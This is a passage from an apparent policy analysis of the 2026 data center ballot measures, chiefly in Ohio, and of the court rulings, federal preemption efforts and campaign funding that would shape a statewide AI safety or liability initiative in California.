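Trackers tally differently worded ballot questions by whether the result limits or allows data centers. A Yes to a ban and a No to rezoning farmland for a data center both count as limits. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a polling firm's results tracker, converts every Yes and No into "Restrict" or "Allow". According to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a Yes vote meant limits in 28 of the 41 November measures and support for development in the other 13. The table sorts the measures by legal effect, using Bonatesta's figures.

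| Kind of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | All passed |
| Partial bans, mostly on large data centers | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | All passed |
| Approvals for particular sites or projects | 6 | All failed |
| New zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| Non-binding questions | 9 | 2 opposing data centers passed, 7 supporting them failed |
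| Extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | Failed |

Only 20 of the 41 measures banned or paused construction, and nine had no legal force. Counts of full bans also differ by source. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts only three, because Ballotpedia treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. Trackers also include some measures that don't concern data centers alone. Port Washington, Wisconsin, for example, voted 66 percent to 34 earlier in the year to require public approval of large tax-subsidized development districts, whatever the developer plans to build.

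Four of the 41 results concerned a single project in Wilmington, Ohio, and nine Ohio communities passed versions of the same text, so these are not 41 independent tests of opinion. Voters' usual tendency to default to No out of caution may have helped defeat the 13 measures that favored data centers, but it can't explain why voters passed 27 of the 28 measures in which a Yes vote imposed limits.

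### Ohio

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, spread over 18 communities. The most common text banned data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts of power. News reports sometimes mistakenly give this limit as 25 megawatts "a month", though a megawatt is a rate. Drawing 25 megawatts all year would use about as much electricity as 20,000 average American homes. The limit allows a company's ordinary server building but rules out the large campuses that AI companies want. In Upper Sandusky, a developer had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant, six times the usual limit, to power a data center next door.

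Sponsors in Grove City set lower limits but did not propose a ban. Their measure requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Two rural townships that had no zoning adopted it so that data center developers would need land zoned for that use.

News outlets reported large margins. The margins below come from The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*, which reprints an Ohio Capital Journal report, and Rogelberg's (2026) *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*.

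| Community | Question | Result | Project in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Financial guarantees from developers who take tax breaks | More than 87% yes | None named |
| Trenton | Ban on large data centers | 80% yes | An 18-building Amazon campus |
| Wilmington | Rezoning of four parcels | About 80% no on each | A $6 billion data center |
| Piqua | Ban within city limits | About two to one in favor | A Meta data center |

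Voters in Piqua also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving the Meta project a year earlier.

Bonatesta says Ashville voters refused to uphold a summary of terms that guided the village's negotiations with the developer, EdgeConneX. Rogelberg describes the result as a vote to block a campus that is already under construction. Rejecting a negotiating document may make a project harder to finish, but it does not ban the project. The Trenton vote will probably not affect a four-building Amazon campus that was already under construction nearby.

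Residents forced most of these votes. Citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures that Ballotpedia then knew of nationwide, and local governments had referred the other seven (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). In Wilmington, opposition was strong even before a campaign began. The city had rezoned land for a data center, and a residents' group petitioned to overturn the decision, although the Highland County Press says city leaders asked voters to rezone the land. The group needed 1,122 signatures, equal to 35 percent of the city's turnout in the previous election for governor (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). It submitted 1,529, nearly half of that turnout.

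Each side's spending is much harder to establish than it is for California's propositions, because Ohio campaigns on local issues file their finance reports with county boards of elections and no single agency adds them up. Statewide turnout set a record, and most voters came to the polls for more prominent contests, so the Ohio results can't be explained by a small group of angry neighbors deciding a low-turnout special election. One of the more prominent contests was a US Senate race in which the winner, Sherrod Brown, called his opponent "the face of data centers."

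### The statewide amendment

Nine of the local texts followed a proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution from a grassroots group, Conserve Ohio. It would have banned data centers with a combined demand of more than 25 megawatts anywhere in the state. The word "combined" would stop a developer from avoiding the ban by splitting a 60-megawatt campus into three 20-megawatt buildings.

The attorney general approved the petition on March 26, 2026, which left the group at most 97 days to collect 413,487 valid signatures by the July 1 deadline, or more than 4,200 a day. In June the group conceded that it would miss the 2026 ballot, according to News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* (2026), and it is now aiming for 2027. A statute would have needed far fewer signatures than a constitutional amendment, but Ohio legislators could have repealed it.

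Record turnout in the November election made the group's next attempt harder, because Ohio requires signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Every 100,000 additional voters add 10,000 signatures to the requirement. *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) therefore describes the turnout as a challenge for the amendment, even though the same voters sided against data centers wherever the issue was on the ballot. But the local campaigns left Conserve Ohio with organizers in many more places than it had in March.

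The group is also using the results to urge the legislature to pass a 12-month statewide moratorium before the end of the year. In Massachusetts, sponsors filed an initiative in August that would require two-thirds approval from local voters and certificates from utilities before a data center could get a permit. It could reach the ballot in November 2028.

### The exceptions

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, produced the only result in favor of data centers on November 3. Voters there rejected a charter amendment by 325 to 105. The amendment would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

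The charter amendment came out of a fight over a data center that Applied Digital is building there, with Oracle as the intended user. Michael Swartz, the amendment's chief supporter, said in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. By then the mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer. Swartz's group had drafted the amendment by January.

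But the amendment would not have affected the data center that had angered people, and it would have added costs to projects in other industries, such as new warehouses. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that its requirements "would have been financially burdensome to a city our size". A Harwood resident who disliked the data center could therefore reasonably have voted No.

After Harwood's vote, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds on December 1 for a data center owned by Serverfarm, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The city council had authorized the bonds in July, and residents petitioned for a referendum with 425 signatures on each of two ordinances. In such deals, the city formally owns the property and leases it to the company, which repays the bonds and makes agreed payments in place of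 property tax. A No vote would have raised the project's costs without prohibiting it.

Including Clarksville's two measures, limits on data centers have won 46 of 49 votes this year. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists two more votes this month. Hollis, Maine, decides on December 8 whether to pause new data centers for 180 days, and Mandan, North Dakota, decides on December 15 whether to ban those of 25 megawatts or more.

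Construction work had already begun in both exceptions, Harwood and Clarksville. *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026) reports that opposition in Clarksville began only after the developers started clearing trees. Building before the vote might explain why limits lost, since opponents have less reason to turn out for a vote that can't stop a project. But a campus was also under construction in Ashville, where voters supported limits. The wording of the question probably mattered too, because neither Harwood nor Clarksville asked people directly whether they wanted a data center.

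### OpenAI's compact

Two days after the November vote, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. The company promises to pay the electricity and energy infrastructure costs of its future data centers, involve residents during planning, and publish each site's water and electricity use. Independent experts would study the noise before a site opens and every year afterwards. Before major spending starts, OpenAI would also provide financial assurances to protect other electricity customers if it delays or cancels the project, according to EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026).

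These promises closely match the complaints behind the ballot measures. OpenAI can hardly have written them in two days, so they respond to a backlash that had been building for months rather than to the election result. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026) attributes the timing to the election, which is probably right about the publication date.

The compact is voluntary and covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. AI companies often rent computing power in buildings they don't own, and the compact would not apply if OpenAI were the tenant in a place like Harwood. OpenAI also says it won't ask public officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, except to protect security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information. A developer could easily argue that its choice of site is competitively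 sensitive, and the site is what residents most want to know about early.

The compact could become enforceable through the community agreements that OpenAI says each campus will have. If a town gets the compact's terms into a signed contract, it could sue over a broken promise. OpenAI also published a policy blueprint asking governments to bind the whole industry. The blueprint would make large electricity users pay for the grid costs they add, and would require officials to disclose tax deals and recover the money when a company misses its targets. Perry's voters had just approved a similar local rule by more than six to one.

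OpenAI is also spending money in the places where it builds. It says it has committed $80 million to community priorities in Effingham County, Georgia, and $40 million in Pike County, Ohio, where it projects 2,500 permanent jobs. Those sums are small compared with the cost of a large data center campus, and they may be a cheap way to prevent a petition.

### What the votes say about AI safety measures

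The 46 wins in 49 votes that supporters of AI regulation can cite concerned the effects of large buildings on their neighbors. Trapnell lists voters' concerns as water and electricity demand, land, noise and pressure on the local grid, and the texts of the measures address the same concerns. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a center that trains the most advanced AI models and one that stores bank records, and none of the types of measure in Bonatesta's breakdown regulates what a model may do.

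The places that voted were also unusual, because a measure needs organized opponents and usually a local government that has sided with the developer, as in Wilmington and Clarksville. Where officials agreed with residents, a vote was often unnecessary. Ohio, for example, had more than 125 local moratoriums by September.

The count excludes campaigns that failed to reach the ballot. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A judge ruled that a tax incentive ordinance in Independence, Missouri, was not open to referendum, and the clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the land.

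Polls suggest that this selection widened the margins but did not create the majorities. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll published in May in which about 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their own area. Trapnell reports a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. The vote shares in Wilmington and Trenton were only about ten points higher than those figures, and Piqua's was slightly lower.

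A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how a well-funded campaign would have changed these results. A developer that loses in one town can often build in another, so it has less reason to spend heavily than Uber had in 2020, when its business model across California was at stake. If the county finance reports show that developers spent little in Ohio, the results resemble the early support for food labels in 2012, before the industry's ads began. If developers spent heavily and still lost four to one, AI companies have much more reason to worry about a statewide vote.

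Others read the results as distrust of AI itself. Some evidence for this comes from the industry. On election night, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people must keep control of the future and that this should limit AI's progress, a concern unrelated to noise or water. The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane predicted that AI would be the "number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election". Gil also notes that the incoming governors of Texas and Georgia, both Democrats, had called for a pause in building data centers.

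This evidence is suggestive at best. Executives who work on AI are likely to see it as a factor in an election result, and Lehane was promoting his own policy program. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide that week, so two governors' victories can't be credited to their position on data centers. The Gallup figure is stronger evidence for this side of the argument, because most respondents presumably had no data center planned nearby. Even so, many people would oppose any large industrial building near their home.

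Precinct results could help show whether local nuisance or distrust of AI drove the vote. If it was nuisance, opposition in a city like Wilmington should be strongest near the site and fade with distance, whereas distrust of AI would produce about the same vote across the city. Comparing opposition to data centers with opposition to warehouses or power plants of similar size would also help, since traffic and noise would not explain any extra opposition to data centers.

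Even if the distrust is real, voters could act on it here without giving up much. People in Trenton can ban a data center and keep using ChatGPT, because the servers can be anywhere. They lose some tax revenue and jobs, but opponents of a project tend to doubt those benefits anyway. If a measure regulated AI models directly, companies could warn voters that they might lose a product they use every day, as Uber did in 2020.

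Perry's measure is the closest of the 41 to a liability rule, because it makes developers put up money in advance in case they break their promises. It also won by the largest margin reported in Ohio. But it applies only to companies that ask the village for a tax break, so a company that dislikes the terms can avoid them by not asking.

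## What courts and federal law can undo

In November 2020 a right-to-repair law won 75 percent of the vote in Massachusetts, and in the summer of 2026 carmakers were still fighting it in court. Opponents can ask judges to keep a measure off the ballot, to strike it down under the state's constitution after it passes, or to rule that federal law overrides it. They would have many more legal grounds to challenge a statewide measure on AI models than a local data center ban, because towns have long had power over land use.

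### Before the vote: unrelated subjects

Many states limit an initiative to one subject, because voters can't amend a text or accept half of it. The Massachusetts constitution requires the parts of a measure to be "related" or "mutually dependent". The state's highest court asks whether the parts share a purpose and whether a reasonable voter could vote yes or no on them as a single policy. It has allowed a long measure that set up a whole system for licensing and taxing marijuana sales, but rejected one that combined tougher penalties for animal cruelty with an end to dog racing.

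The ride-hailing companies' proposals of 2021 failed because of a clause near the end. Most of the text would have made drivers contractors and set their pay and benefits, much as Proposition 22 had done in California. The last substantive section would have barred courts from treating the companies, "directly or indirectly", as the drivers' employers, and put the burden of proof on "any party" who argued otherwise. Twelve voters sued in January 2022, and the court ruled in their favor that June. In *Koussa v. Attorney Gen*, Justice Kafker (2022) concluded that the clause applied to lawsuits by outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by a driver or a passenger assaulted by one.

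An injured person can usually hold a company responsible for an employee's negligence on the job, or for carelessly hiring or keeping a dangerous employee. The clause would have blocked both kinds of claim. A voter might want better pay for drivers without wanting to give up the right to sue Uber after a crash, so Kafker treated these as separate policy decisions. The measure's defenders argued that the limit on lawsuits followed from contractor status. Kafker answered that a side effect is different from an express instruction to judges. He also resolved doubts about the unclear wording against its drafters, since otherwise sponsors would benefit from confusing people. The state attorney general had approved both proposals, and her official summaries did not mention the clause.

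The law firm Fisher Phillips predicted in *Massachusetts High Court Nixes App-Based Driver Ballot Question* (2022), published the next day, that the companies would almost certainly revise the question and try again. They did, and the same court let the new versions go ahead in June 2024 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). The two-year delay probably weakened the companies' position, because the state's lawsuit over drivers' status had reached trial by then.

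An AI measure could easily have the same flaw. A measure that set safety rules for chatbots and, forty sections later, made compliance a complete defense against injury lawsuits would look very much like the Massachusetts ride-hailing clause. Common Sense Media's first California initiative would also have been hard to defend in Massachusetts, because it combined AI audits, a smartphone ban in schools and new rights to sue social media companies.

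California's courts are more lenient and accept any provisions that are reasonably germane to a common purpose. They usually prefer to hear challenges after the election, but in June 2024 the California Supreme Court took a qualified tax measure sponsored by business groups off the ballot because it would have changed the state's basic plan of government. An initiative may amend the state constitution but may not revise it that deeply.

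### After the vote: why Proposition 22 survived

Four drivers and the Service Employees International Union challenged Proposition 22 in February 2021. California's constitution gives the legislature power over workers' compensation, the insurance system for injuries on the job, that is "unlimited by any provision of this Constitution". Proposition 22, which was only a statute, took drivers out of that system by making them contractors, and its amendment clause seemed to stop the legislature from putting them back.

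The trial judge agreed with the drivers and voided the whole measure, because the companies had written that all of it would be invalid if its section on contractor status was struck down. The measure stayed in force during the appeals. In 2023 a divided appeals court reversed him, and on July 25, 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the section.

The case depended on the meaning of "unlimited". Liu (2024), in *Castellanos v. State of California*, pointed out that nobody reads the word literally, because then the governor couldn't veto a workers' compensation bill. Voters added the word in 1918, seven years after they created the initiative process. Liu thought it very unlikely that they meant to restrict that process without saying so, and in 2006 the court had already held that a nearly identical clause on public utilities didn't restrict it. The drivers also argued that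 AB 5, the 2019 law that made them employees, had settled the matter before the companies filed their measure, but Liu replied that this would reward whoever legislated first.

California judges resolve reasonable doubts in favor of the initiative power. Kafker took nearly the opposite approach, but he was dealing with obscure drafting, while Liu was dealing with the scope of the initiative power.

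The appeals court struck out the part of the amendment clause that counted a law on union bargaining as an amendment. According to California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional* (2024), the court found that this definition violated the separation of powers but could be cut without affecting the rest. That ruling allowed the 2025 drivers' union law to pass by ordinary majority.

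The Supreme Court left open whether legislators could give drivers workers' compensation without meeting the seven-eighths threshold or going back to voters. The state's lawyers conceded that the threshold might be unconstitutional when applied to workers' compensation, but the justices would not decide until the legislature passed such a law. The Federalist Society's *California Supreme Court Upholds Prop 22* suggested that lawmakers might take this as an invitation to pass one.

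AI sponsors face less risk from this kind of challenge because California's constitution gives the legislature no special power over AI. A sponsor who expects a conflict with the state constitution can propose a constitutional amendment instead of a statute, but an amendment requires about 328,000 more signatures under the 2026 thresholds. An amendment still doesn't protect against federal law, which overrides state constitutions as well as statutes.

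### Six years of right to repair

Federal law can override state law through preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, which is called express preemption. Judges can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

The Massachusetts right-to-repair law covers cars with telematics, which send data wirelessly. From model year 2022, these cars must have a standardized open platform that gives owners and independent mechanics access to repair data. Carmakers said that no such platform existed and that opening their systems this way would make cars easier to hack, which would violate federal safety law. The state answered that carmakers could comply at once by switching telematics off, as Subaru and Kia had done on new models. Most of the dates below come from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Intent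 to Terminate Non-Enforcement Stipulation* (2023).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 3, 2020 | Voters approve the law |
| November 20, 2020 | The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, sues |
| December 2020 | At the judge's request, the attorney general agrees not to enforce the law until after trial |
| June 2021 | Three-day trial |
| September 2021 to April 2022 | The judge seeks four more extensions of the pause |
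| June 1, 2023 | The attorney general ends the pause |
| June 13, 2023 | The federal car safety regulator tells the court that federal law preempts the state law |
| February 11, 2025 | A new judge dismisses the case |
| February 3, 2026 | A federal appeals court hears the carmakers' appeal |

The pause lasted about 30 months. The carmakers had asked for an injunction, an order blocking the law, but withdrew the request in December 2020 when the court chose to go straight to trial. The pause gave them most of what an injunction would have, though they never had to convince a judge that the law was probably invalid.

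The delay also removed the pressure to comply. In January 2021 the judge warned carmakers that they were "whistling by the graveyard" if they left the law out of their plans. General Motors and Fiat Chrysler still made no effort to comply, and said so in court filings in October 2022. By the time the case was dismissed, dealers were selling 2025 models.

Proposition 22 was in court for almost as long, but it stayed in force throughout, and the companies kept using contractors. The slow litigation helped the companies in both cases because they supported Proposition 22 and opposed the other law.

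Seyfarth's *NHTSA Sides With Automakers, Informs Court That Massachusetts Data Access Law Preempted* (2023) describes a June 2023 letter in which the federal regulator said flatly that the law conflicted with federal safety law. The regulator later seemed to back away and suggested that carmakers could comply with a short-range wireless connection, according to Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025). Repair advocates complained that the law was still stalled months after that compromise.

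Judge Denise Casper, who had taken over the case a month earlier, ruled for the state. MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) reports that she did so partly because the association had no standing to sue for its members and hadn't shown that the law obstructed Congress's purposes. WBUR's *Mass. judge dismisses final 'right to repair' law challenges* (2025) reports that the association responded that some vehicles "may no longer be offered for sale in Massachusetts".

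The appeal is largely about whether a state can tell a company that it may comply by dropping a feature. In a 2013 case on generic drugs, the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can claim a conflict with federal law even if it could avoid the conflict by leaving the market. The state's position is less extreme, because carmakers could keep selling cars without telematics. But the regulator considers telematics important to safety, and one appeals judge said she was "troubled" (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The judges suggested mediation, but Attorney General Andrea Campbell refused, partly because she could not change a statute that voters had passed.

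The court had still not ruled as of August 24, 2026, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026). The association is also suing over the similar measure that Maine voters passed in 2023. Maine has since moved its deadline for the open platform to September 2027.

An AI company could make a version of the carmakers' argument against any measure that requires a test or safeguard nobody has yet built. The state could likewise reply that the company may turn the feature off for local users. The company's argument would be weak at present because there is no comprehensive federal law on AI, whereas the carmakers could point to a federal vehicle safety statute. If Congress passed even a modest AI standard, companies could argue that a state measure conflicts with it.

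### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November Republican leaders were circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt failed too.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made some federal money, including broadband grants, depend on states' cooperation, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It also told the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

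The order's well-known exception for child safety laws applies only to the bill that the advisers were to recommend, so the task force could still sue over a child safety measure. The same limit applies to the other exceptions quoted by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, which cover data center infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI.

Preempting state law takes an act of Congress or a regulation from an agency that Congress has given power over the subject, so a president can't do it by decree. The order therefore also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for such power in laws they already enforce. One theory is that a state rule forcing a model to give less accurate answers would make the company deceive its customers, which federal trade law forbids. The privacy group EPIC rejects the whole approach, and Broadband Breakfast's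 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the group has contested every federal move since the order.

EPIC is right about the president. Its claim about agencies is too broad as a general rule, because valid federal regulations often override state laws. The claim is much stronger for AI, because Congress has never clearly given any agency that power. In the right-to-repair case, a regulator with authority over cars declared a state law preempted, and the court still upheld the law.

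The first real test of the order may be Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, which the order criticized. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info, treats the court fight over that law as the test case.

A more serious threat to AI measures came from a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names its sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the bill would have displaced state laws "related to AI development" for three years. That wording would affect a measure on how companies train and test their most capable models much more than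 one on how chatbots treat minors, although companies would probably argue that designing a chatbot is also development.

By late September, Congress looked unlikely to act on AI before the midterms, apart from a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). States kept passing AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described in June. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will take control in January.

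As of December 2026, no act of Congress overrides state AI laws as a class. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but think a federal standard is possible. A Democratic Congress would presumably want real federal duties in exchange for any preemption, and Trump could veto the result.

A temporary preemption law would not necessarily stop a ballot measure. If Congress passed a three-year ban in mid-2027, voters could approve a measure in November 2028 that took effect when the ban lapsed in mid-2030. The sponsor would be betting that Congress wouldn't renew the ban.

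### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act (1996) already overrides some state rules on technology companies. It prevents online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it bars state claims inconsistent with this rule. In August 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento relied on it to strike down a California law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes.

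It is disputed whether Section 230 protects chatbots. The statute doesn't cover material that a company helped to create, and a chatbot's answer is new text from the company's own model. The law's two original sponsors in Congress have said it was not meant for generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Companies can argue that the model only reworks what users type and what other people wrote. That argument is stronger for a summary of search results than for a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal plans. A measure that also creates rights to sue social media companies, as Common Sense Media's first one did, is easier to attack under Section 230.

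The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. Courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content, and more tolerant of laws about conduct that affect speech only incidentally. Much therefore depends on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage. Her preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, and many First Amendment lawyers think users have a right to receive the words even if the software has no right to produce them.

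NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, has brought many of the relevant cases. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. But the Court made it harder to strike down an entire law in one suit, because challengers must account for all of the law's applications, not just the worst ones.

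A ruling the same year is more worrying for AI measures. A federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make companies report on the risk that children would see harmful content on their services, because this forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject. A sponsor could reduce the legal risk by asking for reports on what a system can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a power company's network, without asking for the company's opinions on which content is harmful.

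Age-check laws are easier to defend in court since the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in 2025 that requires the checks for pornographic sites. The Court's reasoning depended on the state's power to keep such material from minors, so the ruling does not settle whether states can require age checks for general-purpose chatbots. SB 1119, California's new chatbot law, relies on age signals and required safeguards, so lawsuits over it would show how a similar ballot measure might fare.

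### Effects in other states

Even without a federal statute, the Constitution limits how far a state can burden trade between states. The leading recent case concerned Proposition 12, a 2018 California ballot measure that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. California imports almost all its pork, so the rule mostly affects farmers in other states. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices agreed that such effects alone don't make a law invalid, but the measure survived by only five votes to four. The four dissenters wanted a lower court to reconsider whether its costs were excessive.

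In July 2026, a federal appeals court refused to let a Rhode Island truck dealer use that state's law to remove a rival Daimler dealership in Massachusetts, a ruling that might show where the limit lies. Seyfarth explains that the court refused partly because Daimler could have faced contradictory duties in the two states. Barack Ferrazzano's *First Circuit Rejects Rhode Island's Cross-Border Dealer Reach* stresses that the outcome depended on the remedy the dealer sought.

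On that reasoning, California could set conditions for AI services offered to Californians, even if companies found it cheaper to apply the same conditions everywhere. It would have more trouble stopping a company in Texas from training a model there. One of the 2025 California filings would have required AI companies to get a commission's approval before increasing their systems' capabilities. The state could plausibly defend that as a rule about local business for developers based in San Francisco, but for developers outside California it would look like the Rhode Island dealer's request.

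### Which AI measures are most exposed

The ratings are rough estimates based on these cases. The last column assumes that Congress preempts only state laws "related to AI development."

| Kind of measure | Main legal risk | Exposure now | If Congress acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centers | State law on zoning and petitions | Low | Low |
| Safeguards for children who use chatbots | First Amendment | Medium | Medium |
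| Right to sue over injuries caused by AI | Section 230, First Amendment | Medium | Depends on the wording |
| Safety tests and incident reports for the most capable models | First Amendment, for some reports | Low to medium | High |
| State approval before training | Limits on out-of-state effects | Medium to high | High |
| Rules on what chatbots may say to adults | First Amendment | High | High |

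Safety testing changes the most between the last two columns. Under existing law it may be one of the easier statewide measures to defend, but a single act of Congress could undo it. A right to sue is more likely to survive if it is part of general injury law, since Congress often leaves such laws alone when it preempts rules aimed at one industry. But courts may then read it more narrowly than its sponsor hoped.

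A measure also needs someone to defend it in court. Massachusetts' attorneys general spent years defending right to repair, and in California's state courts the companies' committee joined the Castellanos case to defend Proposition 22. Sponsors may not be able to do this in federal court. When California's governor and attorney general refused to defend Proposition 8, the state's ban on same-sex marriage, the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the measure's sponsors had no standing to appeal. A safety measure passed over a governor's objections could be lost the same way if state officials refused to defend it. Letting individuals sue reduces this risk, because a family relying on the law in its own case can defend it even if the state does not.

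## How an AI safety or liability measure would probably run

Barring a special election, Californians can't vote on an AI initiative before November 7, 2028. A sponsor would first have to pay for a petition, probably face a rival measure, and decide whether to withdraw the initiative in exchange for a bill.

### Where and when

California matters most among the initiative states because most of the largest AI developers are based there and its legislature can't freely rewrite what voters pass. Arizona protects voters' laws in a similar way but has much less of the industry. In Colorado and ten other states, legislators can repeal an initiative statute at once, so a company that loses the vote can lobby them to do so. Massachusetts has a long record of technology measures, but sponsors there must submit their text to the legislature first. New York and Texas have no statewide initiative.

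An initiative must qualify by June 29, 2028, to appear on California's 2028 ballot. A sponsor who wants the full signature period should file in July 2027, about three months before the governor has to decide on that year's bills. In 2025, Common Sense Media waited to file until after a veto and ran out of time.

A sponsor can avoid the problem for $2,000 by filing in July, getting the title and summary in September, and paying for signatures only if the governor vetoes the bill, which would leave about five months to collect them. But the measure's wording becomes final 35 days after filing, before anyone knows what the bill will say. Some sponsors start much earlier. *Effort to repeal California's top-two 'jungle' primary system is closer to qualifying* (Gotta, 2026) reported in July that one campaign could already collect signatures for 2028.

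If as many people voted for governor in November 2026 as in 2018, a statute would need about 623,000 signatures and a constitutional amendment about 1 million. At the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature, those petitions would cost about $9.4 million and $15.1 million. Consumer Watchdog's figure for Uber, $3 per signature, is much lower, probably because it is the price of each signature collected, valid or not, and excludes the other costs of a petition drive.

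### Who would file, and who would pay

Trial lawyers could most easily pay for a petition, since they raised about $77 million for their fight with Uber. Unions have the organization, but they may not agree on a target. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, is writing its own AI bill. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, also says that "data centers will be built", and many union members build them.

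AI-safety groups have the most detailed proposals but less money. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the state's law on the most capable AI models, started a nonprofit called Who Decides in September 2026. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the group had raised $10 million and wanted another $20 million in 2027. A single California petition would use nearly a third of that, and the group is concentrating on 11 battleground states.

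AI companies can afford to pay for any petition drive. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to nonprofits and super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates) before the midterms. The super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

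One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The other, Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. They fought hardest over Bores's run for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

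Little evidence supports the October statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so the industry barely tested its money in races where it might have changed the result.

Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races, and nearly all the candidates they favored won (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*). In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million either opposing a labor leader who had been ahead or supporting her rival. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire.

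Supporting legislative candidates is a cheaper way to influence AI law than a ballot campaign. The main committee against Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, raised about twice what the AI super PACs spent on congressional races nationwide. At least nine of the Democrats entering the legislature had business backing, which gives AI companies a reason to prefer a bill and their opponents a reason to prefer a ballot measure.

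### What the polls measure

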